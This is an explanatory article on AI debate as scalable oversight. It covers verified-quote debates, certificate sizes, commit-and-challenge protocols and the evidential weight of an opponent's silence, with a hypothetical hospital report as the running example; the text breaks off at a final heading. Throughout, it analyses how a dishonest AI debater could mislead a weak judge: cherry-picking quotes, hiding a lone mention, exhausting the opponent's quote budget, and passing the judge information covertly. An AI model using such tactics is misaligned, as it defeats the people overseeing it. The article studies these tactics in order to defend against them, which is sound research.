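# Claims about a text that no limited set of quotes can settle, and how debate can handle them

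## Debate with verified quotes, and four kinds of claim it struggles with

In AI safety research, debate is a way of supervising AI systems that know more than the people checking them. Two systems argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who could not have answered it unaided decides between them. In one version, here called quote-limited debate, both debaters have read a long text and the judge has not. The judge sees only a small amount of quoted text, which a program has matched against the original. This suits questions that a sentence or two of the text can answer. But a short quote can't prove many other ordinary claims, such as that a document never mentions a subject, that it mentions the subject on a third of its pages, that it is hostile overall, or that its passages together imply an accusation that none of them states.

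In an example from the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, someone asks an AI system for a big report on public policy or on a scientific experiment. A person has to assess the report, either to train the system to write better ones or to decide whether to act on this one, but that person has not read the underlying material and might not understand it. Scalable oversight is the field that looks for ways to get reliable judgements from people in this position. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that raters who cannot tell true answers from false ones will train a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. Debate adds a second expert, who has read the same material and gains by exposing the first expert's false claims.

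### How a quote-limited debate runs

The fullest version of the procedure comes from Michael and colleagues. Their texts were science fiction stories of about 27,700 characters each, which they picked because nobody can guess the answer to a question about an invented plot from general knowledge. Most of their debaters were people, many of them from New York University's debate team. A debate went like this:

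1. The judge reads a question and two answers, one right and one wrong, and writes down how probable each seems. The debaters have the full story as well, and each has an answer to defend, assigned at random.
2. Both debaters write an opening statement without seeing the other's. A statement may run to 750 characters, of which at most 250 may be quotation.
3. The software highlights every quote that stands word for word in the story. The highlighted words are the only evidence that the judge can take as fact.
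4. The judge answers with questions or doubts and with new probabilities, which both debaters can read. The judge then either ends the debate, in which case those probabilities are the verdict, or pays a small penalty for another round.

The quote budget is 250 characters per debater, so two debaters can quote at most 1.8% of an average story per round. Without the penalty, they could go on quoting until the judge had the whole story, which would defeat the purpose of the debate. The judge's score is log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Raising p from 80% to 83% roughly offsets the penalty for one extra round. The logarithm also means the judge does best by reporting his true confidence, since overstating it lowers his score on average.

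Other experiments used different setups. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used AI debaters, a fixed three rounds and 150 words per argument. Their tool tagged quotes that matched the story as verified and all others as unverified. Debaters could still present invented quotes, but the researchers instructed the judge to trust only verified ones.

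A check of this sort reliably establishes that the quoted words are in the text, but nothing more. If the quote is atypical of the text, is taken back in the next sentence, or is irrelevant to the question, the opponent has to point that out, using its own budget.

Researchers have complained that the set-up is contrived. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, describe the judge as "artificially" limited, because the gap between people and much more capable systems will probably lie in reasoning and skill as well as in access to documents. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) repeats the point. Some newer work no longer uses a hidden text. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for example, the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer. The criticism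 seems right when reading tests are used to stand in for every kind of oversight, but it has less force where the question really is about a long text. An official who has a week to deal with ten thousand pages of disclosures is in the same position as the blind judge, because there isn't time to read them all.

Experiments of this kind have mostly compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears a single expert who may be arguing for the wrong answer. According to the summary in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges have generally done better with debate.

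### From pixels to quotes

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate in *AI safety via debate*. Two agents each state an answer to a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent said the most useful true things, and one agent's win is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which they say can be tested in any given setting.

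They also explain why such a debate can be short. Suppose, for example, that Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes two weeks. Each attacks the other's weakest point instead of listing everything there is to say about beaches and weather, so the judge follows a single path through a very large tree of possible arguments. If both debaters play well, the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree.

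When material is too large to show the judge, Irving and colleagues let the agents reveal small parts of it, such as a piece of a web page or a region of an enormous photograph, on the condition that the revealed part cannot be a lie. Two people cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin. Verified quotes apply the same condition to text.

One experiment tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw an image that the judge, a neural network, did not see. One program named the true digit and the other a false one. They then took turns uncovering one pixel each, until the judge had four or six pixels and decided which of the two digits fitted them better. The judge had learned to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels, and with such pixels it was right 48.2% of the time when it saw four and 59.4%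 when it saw six. When the debaters picked the pixels, the honest one won on 85.2% of images with four pixels and 88.9% with six, and to win an image it had to beat all nine possible lies. When the liar did not have to name its digit in advance, the honest win rates fell to 59.7% and 74.4%.

The honest player's defeats were concentrated on a few digits. It was easy to persuade the judge that a 5 was an 8, or that a 4 was a 9. To show that a 5 is not an 8, the honest player would have had to point to a blank spot where an 8 has a stroke, but the rules allowed players to reveal only pixels with ink in them. Irving and colleagues attribute the pattern to this restriction, probably rightly. The defeats are still relevant to debates about texts, because the honest player knew that something was absent and had no way to show it.

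They also sketched a game for people to play. Two players look at a photograph of a cat or a dog and describe it to a judge who cannot see it. Each player may reveal one pixel. If Alice says a certain pixel is green and Bob knows this is false, he can reveal that pixel and win. If he doesn't, he effectively concedes that she is right. They suggested the same game with a Wikipedia page, revealing one word instead of one pixel. They found lying extremely difficult in informal play, but ran no formal experiment.

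Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, built agents that searched a passage for the sentences most likely to convince a judge of a given answer. The questions came from school reading exams and had four options each. People who saw none of the passage picked the agent's answer 52.5% of the time when it was right and 15.8% of the time when it was wrong. Seeing one sentence chosen by the best agent raised these figures to 74.6% and 31.1%. An exact quote from the passage therefore helped people pick the right answer, but it also roughly doubled how often they picked the wrong answer the agent was supporting.

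Two systems then used quotation in ordinary question answering. WebGPT, which Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built on the language model GPT-3, searched the web, saved extracts from web pages and wrote an answer that cited them as references. Human raters judged the answer using only these references. Nakano and colleagues call references "far from a panacea". Their procedure rewarded the model for picking extracts that raters would find convincing, whether or not they were fair, and the citations made its answers look more authoritative than they were. In one case the model used an unreliable source to say that you can make a wish come true by the power of thought.

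*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) presented GopherCite, which went further in guaranteeing that quotes were real. Each answer paired a claim with a supporting extract, and as the model wrote the extract, the software allowed only wording that occurred in the source. Raters then judged whether the claim was a plausible reply and whether the extract was enough to support it. On a filtered set of factual questions, 80% of answers passed both tests, and 90% did when the system could decline a little under a third of the questions.

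The same team also measured the gap between supported and true answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported. When raters judged the answers alone, for literal truth, only 22.2% were both truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite replied "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues partly blame the format, because a true answer has nothing to quote if no page says that Red Bull does not make wings grow. The percentages are for a 2022 model and are weak evidence about current ones, but the explanation does not depend on how good the model is.

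Both teams suggested debate as a remedy for cherry-picking, with an opponent who looks for quotes on the other side. Menick and colleagues also saw that this might not work for some facts that follow from a body of text but that no brief quotation supports. For example, "No US President was ever an AI researcher" would require evidence of every president's occupation. They thought debate could handle this claim, since it stands if the opponent finds nothing against it. For statistical claims, such as that fewer than 30% of Wikipedia's articles about plants contain the word "foam", they said only that stronger protocols would be necessary.

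### The hospital report

A hypothetical hospital inspection report has 64 numbered passages, each short enough for a judge to read in full. Two debaters have read the whole report. Together they may show the judge a total of eight passages, an eighth of the report, which is generous compared with 1.8% a round.

One debater says that the report records a broken lift. She quotes passage 17: "The lift to the third floor was out of service on both days of our visit." The system confirms the wording, which settles the dispute, because nothing in the other 63 passages can change the fact that the report records a broken lift. A later passage could correct passage 17 and show that the lift was working, but that would refute a different claim, that the lift was broken. GopherCite's answer about the wings shows what happens when a judge confuses the two claims.

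Now she makes an absence claim, that the report never mentions fire safety. She can reveal eight passages about catering and car parking, none of which mentions fire, but the judge still knows nothing about the other 56. A blank pixel, which the MNIST rules ruled out, would have been more useful evidence, because an 8 must have ink in particular places, while a mention of fire safety could appear anywhere. If she is wrong, her opponent can refute her with one quote, such as a line in passage 41 about a blocked fire exit.

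The claim that 23 passages record a complaint is a count claim, which is harder for the opponent to refute. Eight quoted complaints prove only that there are at least eight. If the opponent says the true number is 31, he can quote complaints too, but each quote from either debater is compatible with both figures. A judge with time to read all 23 passages cited by the debater who made the claim would learn only that there are at least 23.

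The claim that the report's tone is critical is a tone or theme claim, and both debaters can find plenty of quotes. She reveals a passage that calls the state of the wards "wholly unacceptable". He reveals one that praises the kindness of the nurses. Both are genuine, and an inspection report of any length will contain some of each. The judge needs to know the balance over all 64 passages, but he sees only a handful that the debaters picked for being one-sided. Two careful people could also read the whole report and still disagree about its tone, a difficulty that the lift example does not share.

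The last claim is that the report holds the manager responsible for the hospital's failings. No passage says so, but someone who has read the whole report infers it from three facts: the manager drew up the night rota (passage 9), two wards shared one nurse at night (passage 30), and nearly all the serious incidents happened at night (passage 52). A conclusion that no single passage states, and that follows only from many of them together, is a distributed inference. The judge can confirm every quote but must still take the step from the quotes to the conclusion on trust. One unread passage could undo that step, even if it looks unimportant. For example, passage 58 might note in half a line that the regional board fixes staffing levels for all its hospitals, which reads like administrative detail to anyone who doesn't have the other three passages in mind.

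## Why fixed quotes fail and what an exchange between opponents adds

The judge of the hospital report can see only eight of its 64 passages. We can calculate how many passages are needed to settle each kind of claim, and some claims need all 64, however well the quotes are chosen. A debate can still reach the right verdict on many of these claims, because an opponent who has read the whole report can point the judge to the one place where a false claim fails.

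### How many passages a proof needs

Suppose each passage either mentions fire safety or doesn't, and any reader can tell which. A claim about the report is then a function of 64 yes-or-no values. A certificate is a set of revealed passages that proves the claim, meaning that the function has the same value whatever the unrevealed passages contain (Kayal, Laplante and colleagues, 2026, *Certification complexity of Boolean functions*). Its size is the number of passages in it.

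The simplest example comes from a survey by Buhrman and de Wolf (2002), *Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity*. If a claim is true whenever at least one of n values is a yes, a single yes proves it, but proving it false requires all n values. Likewise, one quote can prove that a report mentions fire safety, but proving that it never does requires the entire report.

Suppose a debater reveals 63 passages of a report, none of which mentions fire, and withholds passage 41. That passage could be about car parking or about a blocked fire exit. The claim is true in one case and false in the other, but the judge sees the same 63 passages. He must therefore give the same verdict in both cases, so he will be wrong in one of them. The same argument works whichever passage is withheld, so 63 passages are never enough.

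An exact count fails for the same reason. If the judge has seen 63 passages, and 23 of them record a complaint, the true total is 23 or 24, depending on the last one. Other counts are cheaper:

| Claim about n passages | Passages needed to prove it | Passages needed to refute it | Hospital report (prove / refute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X occurs | 1 | n | 1 / 64 |
| X occurs in at least k passages | k | n − k + 1 | 23 / 42, for k = 23 |
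| X occurs in most passages | more than n/2 | at least n/2 | 33 / 32 |
| X never occurs | n | 1 | 64 / 1 |
| X occurs in exactly k passages | n | k + 1 if the true number is higher, n − k + 1 if it is lower | 64 / 24 or 42, for k = 23 |
| X occurs in an even number of passages | n | n | 64 / 64 |

Proving that something is absent from a text requires checking every passage, but a single quote can disprove it. When the claim of absence is true, the opponent has nothing to quote, and the judge has to decide how strongly the lack of a quote supports the claim. People are unlikely to ask whether the number of complaints is even, but the question is a good test because neither debater can settle it with fewer than 64 passages.

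A claim about the whole document can still have a small certificate. Suppose the report has eight chapters of eight passages each, and one debater says that every chapter records at least one complaint. If this is true, eight passages prove it, one from each chapter. If it is false, the eight passages of a chapter without complaints refute it. Kayal and colleagues use a function of this shape to show how much easier it can be to certify an answer than to compute it. The budget of eight is therefore enough for this claim but can't prove that the report contains no complaints, although both claims are about all 64 passages.

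These sizes assume that a hidden passage could contain anything. A judge who knows that the inspectorate puts every remark on fire safety in the chapter on buildings needs to see only that chapter. In practice, though, someone has to vouch for that layout, and the blocked fire exit might be mentioned in the chapter on catering.

A judge who has been shown some passages must also be able to tell whether they are enough. He can do this by arithmetic for counts, but it is harder for more complicated claims. *Certification with an NP Oracle* (2022) notes that checking whether a proposed certificate is valid is, in general, a coNP-complete problem, which means that no known method is fast in every case. In the accusation against the hospital manager, for example, passages 9, 30 and 52 look sufficient to anyone who doesn't know about passage 58.

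### Commit and challenge

A certificate convinces a judge who trusts neither debater. A debate guarantees the right verdict if the debater with the true answer plays well. This guarantee is weaker, but the judge can read far less.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a judge must read to settle a question by debate. In its model, two debaters, Alice and Bob, both know the text and argue for opposite answers to a yes-or-no question about it. They take turns writing messages. The judge then reads a limited number of bits from the text and the messages, one at a time, and can use each bit to decide where to look next. The debate query complexity of the question is the smallest number of bits for which some set of rules guarantees the honest debater a win, whatever the other one writes. The messages can be any length, because the measure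 counts only what the judge reads.

Their main technique is commit and challenge, which they call cross-examination, a term with another meaning in earlier work on debate. One debater states all the intermediate results, and the other points to one alleged error for the judge to check.

For example, Alice claims that an even number of the 64 passages record a complaint. For each passage, she writes an entry, "even" or "odd", for the number of complaints up to and including that passage. Bob disputes entry 37. The judge reads entries 36 and 37, which are both "odd", and passage 37 itself. If the passage records a complaint, entry 37 should be "even", and Alice loses. Otherwise, she wins.

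If her claim is false, her last entry is false too, so the list has a first false entry. The entry before it is true, so the false one can't follow from that entry and its own passage. (If the first false entry is entry 1, it contradicts passage 1.) Bob challenges that entry. If her claim is true, she can write 64 true entries, and no challenge will succeed. The judge has read one passage, while a certificate would have needed all 64. A list of running totals would settle an exact count in the same way.

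The general form replaces the list with a circuit, a network of simple gates that each take two yes-or-no values and give one back. An "and" gate, for instance, gives a yes only if both of its inputs are yes. Any yes-or-no function of a text can be computed by some circuit, and its size, s, is the number of gates. The debate then has four steps:

1. Alice, who argues that the answer is no, writes down the output of every gate.
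2. Bob either accepts her values or points to one gate. It may be a gate whose output doesn't follow from its two inputs, or the final gate if she has given it a yes.
3. The judge reads Bob's pointer. Picking out one gate among s takes log₂(s) bits.
4. The judge reads three more bits, the value of that gate and the values of its two inputs, and checks them against the rule for the gate.

The judge reads log₂(s) + 3 bits in total, where s is the number of gates. As before, Bob can always find a gate with an error when Alice is lying. If the gates are ordered so that each comes after its inputs, the first wrong value has correct inputs, so the error is visible at that gate alone. The even-number claim needs 63 gates that each output yes when exactly one of their two inputs is yes. The pointer then takes six bits, so the judge reads nine in all.

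The software has to lock the values in Alice's list before Bob points to an entry. If she could edit the list afterward, she could repair entry 37 and move the error to entry 50.

An ordinary counter-quote is the simplest case of this procedure. When Alice says that the report never mentions fire safety, she has no intermediate results to state. Bob names passage 41, which takes six bits, and the judge finds out whether the passage mentions fire, which adds one bit for a total of seven.

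Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a method in which nobody has to write out the whole computation. The debaters start at the final gate and work down through the circuit together. If Alice says an "and" gate is a no, she has to name an input that is a no, since at least one must be. If she says an "or" gate is a no, Bob has to name an input that is a yes. They end at a single bit of the text, which the judge reads. The holiday argument about Alaska and Bali works the same way. The judge reads one bit for each layer of the circuit and one at the end, so a shallow circuit requires few bits and a deep one requires many. For a circuit with n² gates in n layers, the judge reads n + 1 bits with this method and 2 log₂(n) + 3 with commit and challenge.

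### Twenty bits out of a million

The logarithm makes these numbers grow very slowly. A million bits is about 125,000 characters of plain text, the length of four and a half of the stories Michael and colleagues used. Log₂ of a million is just under 20, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a judge of a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries, "regardless of the computational complexity" of the question.

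That last phrase is too generous, because the figure applies only to questions whose circuits have about as many gates as the text has bits. The bound is 23 for those questions and 43 for a circuit with a trillion gates. But the judge needs only one more bit each time the computation doubles in size.

Of the 23 bits, 20 spell out Bob's pointer. The other three are values that the judge compares, and at most two of those come from the text. A person can read a pointer like "See passage 41" in a second and passage 41 itself in perhaps a minute. For an official with ten thousand pages of disclosures, the theorem means in practice that she reads one passage, and the exact number of bits hardly matters. The debaters do the rest of the work, since Alice's list is as long as the computation and Bob has to check all of it.

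No other set of rules could do much better. If the answer can depend on every part of the text, then for each part, some course of debate must lead the judge to read it. Otherwise a liar could misreport that part without being caught. A judge who reads ℓ bits, with each bit deciding where he looks next, can reach fewer than 2^ℓ places across all possible debates. To cover all n parts, ℓ must therefore exceed log₂(n). For 64 passages this means at least seven bits, the number that the counter-quote about the fire exit requires. Letting the judge choose at random where to look hardly helps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that even if he may be wrong one time in three, he must read at least log₂(n) − 3 bits.

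According to the paper's main theorem, debate can settle a question with a number of bits proportional to log n exactly when the question belongs to a class called PSPACE/poly. PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. "Moderate" here means that the amount grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The suffix "/poly" lets the computer also consult a crib sheet of moderate length, which can be different for each input length but must be the same for all inputs of that length.

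Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that a judge with so little time can supervise such a long computation because the debaters take turns. One message can prove that a puzzle has a solution by presenting it. An exchange can settle questions of the form "is there a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move...", and if the number of rounds may grow with the input, such exchanges cover all of PSPACE. A long computation fits this form. Alice states what the computer's memory holds halfway through, Bob says which half contains a mistake, and they keep splitting the disputed half until only two neighbouring steps remain for the judge to check.

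Irving and colleagues had already proved this for a judge who reads the entire transcript. Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply commit and challenge to the judge himself. After the debate, Alice also writes out every step by which a careful judge would reach his verdict, Bob points to one wrong step, and the real judge checks only that step. The converse is easier to see, because a judge who reads so few bits could look in only a moderate number of places. A moderately long debate is therefore enough, and the crib sheet can list everything he might do in a table of moderate length.

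Claims about the hospital report need almost none of this power. Their circuits are small enough for a patient person to evaluate by hand. If a debate about such a claim goes wrong, it is probably because one of the theorem's assumptions doesn't hold.

### A debater who has to guess

The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited abilities. Claims about absence and counts require much less, because Bob only has to repeat Alice's work and compare the results, but he has to do it without mistakes. If he misses half a line in passage 41 that contradicts Alice's claim of absence, he no longer meets the proof's assumption about the honest debater, and the false claim survives.

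On harder questions he may not be able to repeat the work. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, an earlier paper by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, therefore limits both debaters to computations of moderate length. It proves that, under certain assumptions, they can still justify any such computation with a constant number of questions to a human judge.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe a version of debate for human judgements that vary each time the same question is asked. Alice states a probability at each step, and Bob may stop her at any step. If he does, the judge samples that step many times to check whether her probability was close enough. The number of samples is 192d² log 100, where d is 150 times a factor K, rounded up, and K measures how strongly the final answer reacts to small errors along the way. With K = 1,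 a single challenge takes about 20 million samples or more. Proofs of this sort seldom try to keep constants small, so this figure doesn't predict how many samples would be needed in practice, but "constant" here means only that the number of samples doesn't grow with the input.

Bob may also know that Alice's conclusion is false without knowing which part of her argument is wrong. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) ask when guessing is enough to find it. In their example, Alice says that two thirds of the published papers on some question support her view, and both sides accept that the majority decides. If the majority is actually against her, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers as support. If Bob picks one of the papers she cites at random, the chance that it is misreported is at least (1/6)/(2/3), or one in four. A few draws will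 probably expose her. But if she says that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single misreported paper is enough to reverse the result, and he may have to check all 50 to find it.

Fractional block sensitivity is the general measure of this fragility. Each part of Alice's argument gets a weight, so that any set of errors large enough to overturn her conclusion weighs at least 1 in total. The weights are chosen to make their sum, ρ, as small as possible. If errors do overturn her conclusion and Bob picks a part at random in proportion to the weights, he hits a false one with probability at least 1/ρ. With a two-thirds majority of n papers, each cited paper needs a weight of 6/n, so ρ is 4. Kayal and colleagues list the same quantity as equal, up to a constant factor, to the randomised version of certificate size.

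Under the rules that Li and colleagues propose, Alice breaks her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can win immediately by showing that ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, he picks a part at random, and Alice breaks it into smaller parts. After d levels, the judge checks the remaining claim. If Alice lied about the original claim, this process exposes her with probability at least 1/ρ^d. For example, splitting each claim into 99 parts over three levels produces 970,299 small claims, but if ρ = 4, following one random path exposes a lie with probability at least 1/64. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if the debaters can only consult human judgement and can't analyse how it works.

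An absence claim is as fragile as a claim can be. It says that passage 1 doesn't mention fire, passage 2 doesn't, and so on, and it is false if any one of those parts is false. Every passage therefore needs a weight of 1, and ρ is n. If only one passage of the hospital report mentions fire, an opponent who picks a passage at random has a 1 in 64 chance of finding it, and one who picks eight has a 1 in 8 chance. An opponent who guesses therefore adds little. The exchange helps with absence claims only when the opponent has searched the text and knows where to point.

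Li and colleagues defend the limit on ρ by saying that one should distrust an argument that collapses if a single piece of fuzzy evidence changes. That is reasonable for a survey of the research literature, but applied to documents it would forbid some sensible questions, such as whether a contract contains any other clause on termination. For these questions, requiring a thorough search seems better than ruling the claim out.

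### Agreeing on what the question means

The proof that commit and challenge works also requires everyone to know the function in advance, including every gate. For the hospital report, the debaters and the judge would have to agree beforehand on what counts as recording a complaint. Otherwise, Alice can count a patient's remark about cold soup when she needs a higher number, and exclude a similar remark when Bob challenges her on it.

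Researchers at OpenAI ran into this problem in 2019, in debates between people. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes how they first tried texts with limited quotation and then settled on physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. They wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. In free-form debates, the dishonest debater dodged questions and changed the subject. When new rules confined the dispute to one narrow claim, he said he had meant whatever suited him at that point, and 250 characters were too few to establish which meaning he had intended.

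Their remedy was also called cross-examination, but it works differently from commit and challenge. A debater puts a question of up to 200 characters to a copy of his opponent, taken at the moment when the opponent wrote some earlier statement. The copy has no access to the rest of the debate, so it can't adjust its answer to suit later arguments. The questioner can ask roughly ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. In the hospital debate, Bob would ask the Alice who had just written her list whether grumbles about soup count. If her answers are consistent, he knows which of her entries to attack, and if they aren't, he shows the judge the contradiction. Software debaters can be copied in this way, and Barnes and colleagues devised games that approximate the method for people.

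In commit and challenge, Alice writes down everything and Bob points to one item. With copies, she doesn't have to write everything down, because an earlier version of her supplies any detail on request. In theory, this extends debate beyond PSPACE to a class called NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are too long to write out. Holland and colleagues describe a protocol that combines the two techniques, which they call debate with cross-examination. Bob interrupts Alice at a doubtful step, and each of them obtains random numbers from a copy of the other.

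Even when the question is clear, AI debaters may not know how the judge decides. Lechner and colleagues point out that most of the theory assumes debaters know the judge's rule, whereas in training they would have to learn it from the judge's verdicts. They construct cases in which opposed debaters can never learn to give the right answers, while two cooperating debaters learn after a fixed number of mistakes. These artificial examples show that a system in training may not find a winning honest strategy even when one exists, but they don't show that opposition is generally harmful.

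### A last step that one passage decides

At the end of the proof, the judge checks three bits against the rule for a gate, which any competent person can do without error. In a debate about a text, he reads a passage and decides whether it records a complaint, which is usually but not always easy. If he rules wrongly on the challenged passage, the wrong side wins the debate, even if the other 63 entries are accurate.

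During training, one error by the judge can lead to several mistakes by the learner. Lechner and colleagues show that for any fixed number d greater than 1, there are learning problems in which the best learner makes d mistakes if the judge never errs. If the judge errs in k rounds, every learner makes a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to d times k. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, k wrong labels may add only slightly more than k mistakes in the long run. The result concerns specially built problems, but it is a reason to prefer challenges that end in a plain question about a short passage.

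Some claims can't be reduced to such a question. In a debate about tone, the debaters could agree to label each passage as critical or not and then count, but they would still argue about the labels. In the debate about the accusation against the manager, every passage means what it appears to mean, and the debaters disagree about what the passages show together.

Even when the verdict is correct, the debaters can also influence what else the judge learns. Holland and colleagues study a debater who wants to win and also to convey something the judge didn't ask about. In their protocol the judge tolerates small inaccuracies in Alice's probabilities, so she can shift each of them slightly without losing, and the information she conveys this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Alice can't do this with a list of even and odd entries, because each entry is either right or wrong.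 Bob, however, chooses which passage the judge will read. If Alice's list is correct, he will lose whichever passage he chooses, so he can point to the one that calls the wards "wholly unacceptable". The judge will correctly rule against him, but will have read only that passage of the report.

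## Claims that the text never says something

One quote is enough to disprove a false claim that a text never says something, and the judge has to read only that quote. But if an opponent offers no quote against the claim that the hospital report never mentions fire safety, the judge can't tell whether the claim is true or the opponent missed the mention of a blocked fire exit in passage 41.

### The weight of silence

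Treating an opponent's failure to produce a counter-quote as evidence that none exists is an argument from silence. Its strength depends on d, the probability that, if the text contained a mention, the opponent would find it and show it to the judge.

If the report does mention fire safety, the opponent stays silent with probability 1 − d. If it doesn't, he is certain to stay silent, because the software catches invented quotes. Silence is therefore 1/(1 − d) times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the judge should multiply his odds by that ratio:

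odds of absence after silence = odds of absence before × 1/(1 − d)

If the judge starts at even odds and the opponent shows no mention, the odds that the text contains none rise to 10 to 1, or 91%, when d = 0.9, and to 2 to 1, or 67%, when d = 0.5. If the opponent would never have shown a mention, d is 0 and the odds stay even.

| d | Ratio | Judge starts at 10% | Judge starts at 50% | Judge starts at 90% |
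|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 18% | 67% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 53% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 92% | 99% | 99.9% |

The result depends heavily on the judge's starting probability. Hospital inspectors usually write something about fire, so he might reasonably start at 10% that the report never mentions it, and silence from a good opponent would then leave him near 50%. No value of d below 1 makes him certain. An opponent with d = 1 has in effect read all 64 passages for the judge, as much reading as a certificate would have required.

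The value of d also depends on how often the text mentions the subject. An opponent who notices each mention with probability 0.5, independently of the others, will find at least one of four mentions 94% of the time, but a single mention only half the time. Real documents often repeat themselves. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found that 574 of 1,791 facts (32%) in a set of clinical notes appeared in more than one place. An opponent's silence is therefore good evidence that a report has no chapter on fire safety, but weaker evidence that it doesn't mention fire safety at all.

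A dishonest debater has also read the report, so she can choose to deny something that appears only once, in an unlikely place. An opponent who catches 90% of false claims of absence about ordinary subjects may catch far fewer of hers, so the judge should use the lower rate.

A second opponent helps only if he makes different mistakes from the first. Two opponents who each have d = 0.9, and whose oversights are unrelated, would move the judge from even odds to 100 to 1. If the second is a copy of the first and overlooks the same passages, the odds stay at 10 to 1.

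### How a mention can fail to reach the judge

The judge sees a counter-quote only if the opponent comes across the passage, recognises it as a mention, has some quotation allowance left, has a turn left, and wants to show it. Multiplying the probabilities of these steps, each conditional on the earlier ones succeeding, gives d. If each step has a 95% probability, d is only 77%, and an opponent's failure to show a counter-quote raises the judge's confidence in the claim from 50% to 82%.

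The weak point is the search. An opponent who samples eight of the 64 passages has a 1 in 8 chance of finding a lone mention, so if he finds nothing, the judge's confidence that there is no mention rises only from 50% to 53%. An opponent who searches for the word "fire" covers the whole report but can miss a paraphrase. He finds the blocked fire exit, and perhaps an irrelevant line about a cook who was fired, but misses a remark that nobody had tested the smoke alarms since the spring. A debater who wants to hide a mention will prefer one that a keyword search won't find.

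The quote limit seems less of an obstacle, since a line about a blocked exit is far shorter than the 250 characters that Michael and colleagues allowed per statement. The limit matters when the opponent has already used up his allowance. A debater can cause this by making a dozen absence claims in one speech, since each takes only a few words to make but requires a quote to refute. Her opponent will answer the ones that seem most important. His silence on the others shows mainly that he ran out of room, so the judge shouldn't give it full weight.

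Timing can reduce d to zero. If a debater first says in her closing statement that the report never mentions fire safety, her opponent cannot reply. Debaters also cannot reply to each other within a round if they write without seeing each other's text, as they did for the opening statements in the experiment by Michael and colleagues. Judges in that experiment could add a round for a penalty of 0.05 points, which would be well worthwhile here. Suppose the right answer depends entirely on the absence claim, and the judge thinks the claim is 50% likely to be true. If he stops, he scores −1. If he adds a round in which an opponent with d = 0.9 can reply, his expected score is about −0.29, including the penalty.

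An opponent who expects to win on other grounds may also have no reason to search the whole report. Even if he finds the passage, he may not show it, because it could hurt his own case. If he is trying to blame the manager, for example, he would not want to quote passage 41 if it went on to say that the manager had the exit cleared within the hour. In consultancy there is no opponent, so d is zero and the judge has only the expert's word.

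The judge can see whether the opponent had a turn and some budget left, but not how well the opponent searched. Someone would have to measure that beforehand, for instance by planting mentions in similar reports and counting how many of them opponents of the same kind produce.

### When the counter-quote is open to dispute

Now suppose the report has no line about a blocked exit. The opponent's best evidence is passage 22, which says that a trolley was holding open the doors to the east stairwell. Anyone who has worked in a hospital will recognise these as fire doors, but the passage doesn't call them that. He says the passage mentions fire safety, and she says it is about trolleys.

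The judge can treat this as two separate doubts, whether passage 22 counts as a mention and whether the report contains any other mention. The claim of absence is true only if the answer to both is no. If q is the probability that passage 22 counts, the claim's probability is (1 − q) times the probability that there is no other mention. The opponent's choice of quote is evidence about the second doubt, because he would have quoted a plain mention if he had found one. If q is 0.3 and his failure to quote anything plainer leaves a 91% chance that no other mention exists, the claim has about a 64% chance of being true.

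Further borderline quotes don't necessarily add much, because they may all depend on the same question. If the opponent produces five passages about propped-open fire doors, a judge who decides that one doesn't count as a mention of fire safety should decide the same about the other four. If he instead treated the passages as independent and gave each a 30% chance of counting, he would wrongly lower the claim's probability to 17%, even before considering the rest of the report.

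Some disputes come from the wording of the claim. Suppose a debater claims that an inspection report never mentions fire safety, and her opponent quotes a passage saying that fire safety was outside the scope of the inspection. The quote refutes her claim, but it supports what she probably meant, which is that the report contains no findings about fire safety. The judge should rule on the claim as the debater worded it. If the rules let her switch to the other version after seeing the quote, she can avoid losing to a quote that refutes what she said.

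As with the hospital complaints, it helps to agree in writing beforehand on what counts. Fox and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they asked pairs of AI models to grade how serious a missing medical fact was. Without written criteria, two models agreed barely more often than chance (kappa was 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With written criteria, kappa was 0.66. The two tests used different models and facts, so the criteria may not account for the whole improvement. Written criteria also won't cover every case like the trolley, and for the cases they miss, a probability such as 64% is a more honest verdict than a yes or a no.

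### Whether AI judges notice an incomplete search

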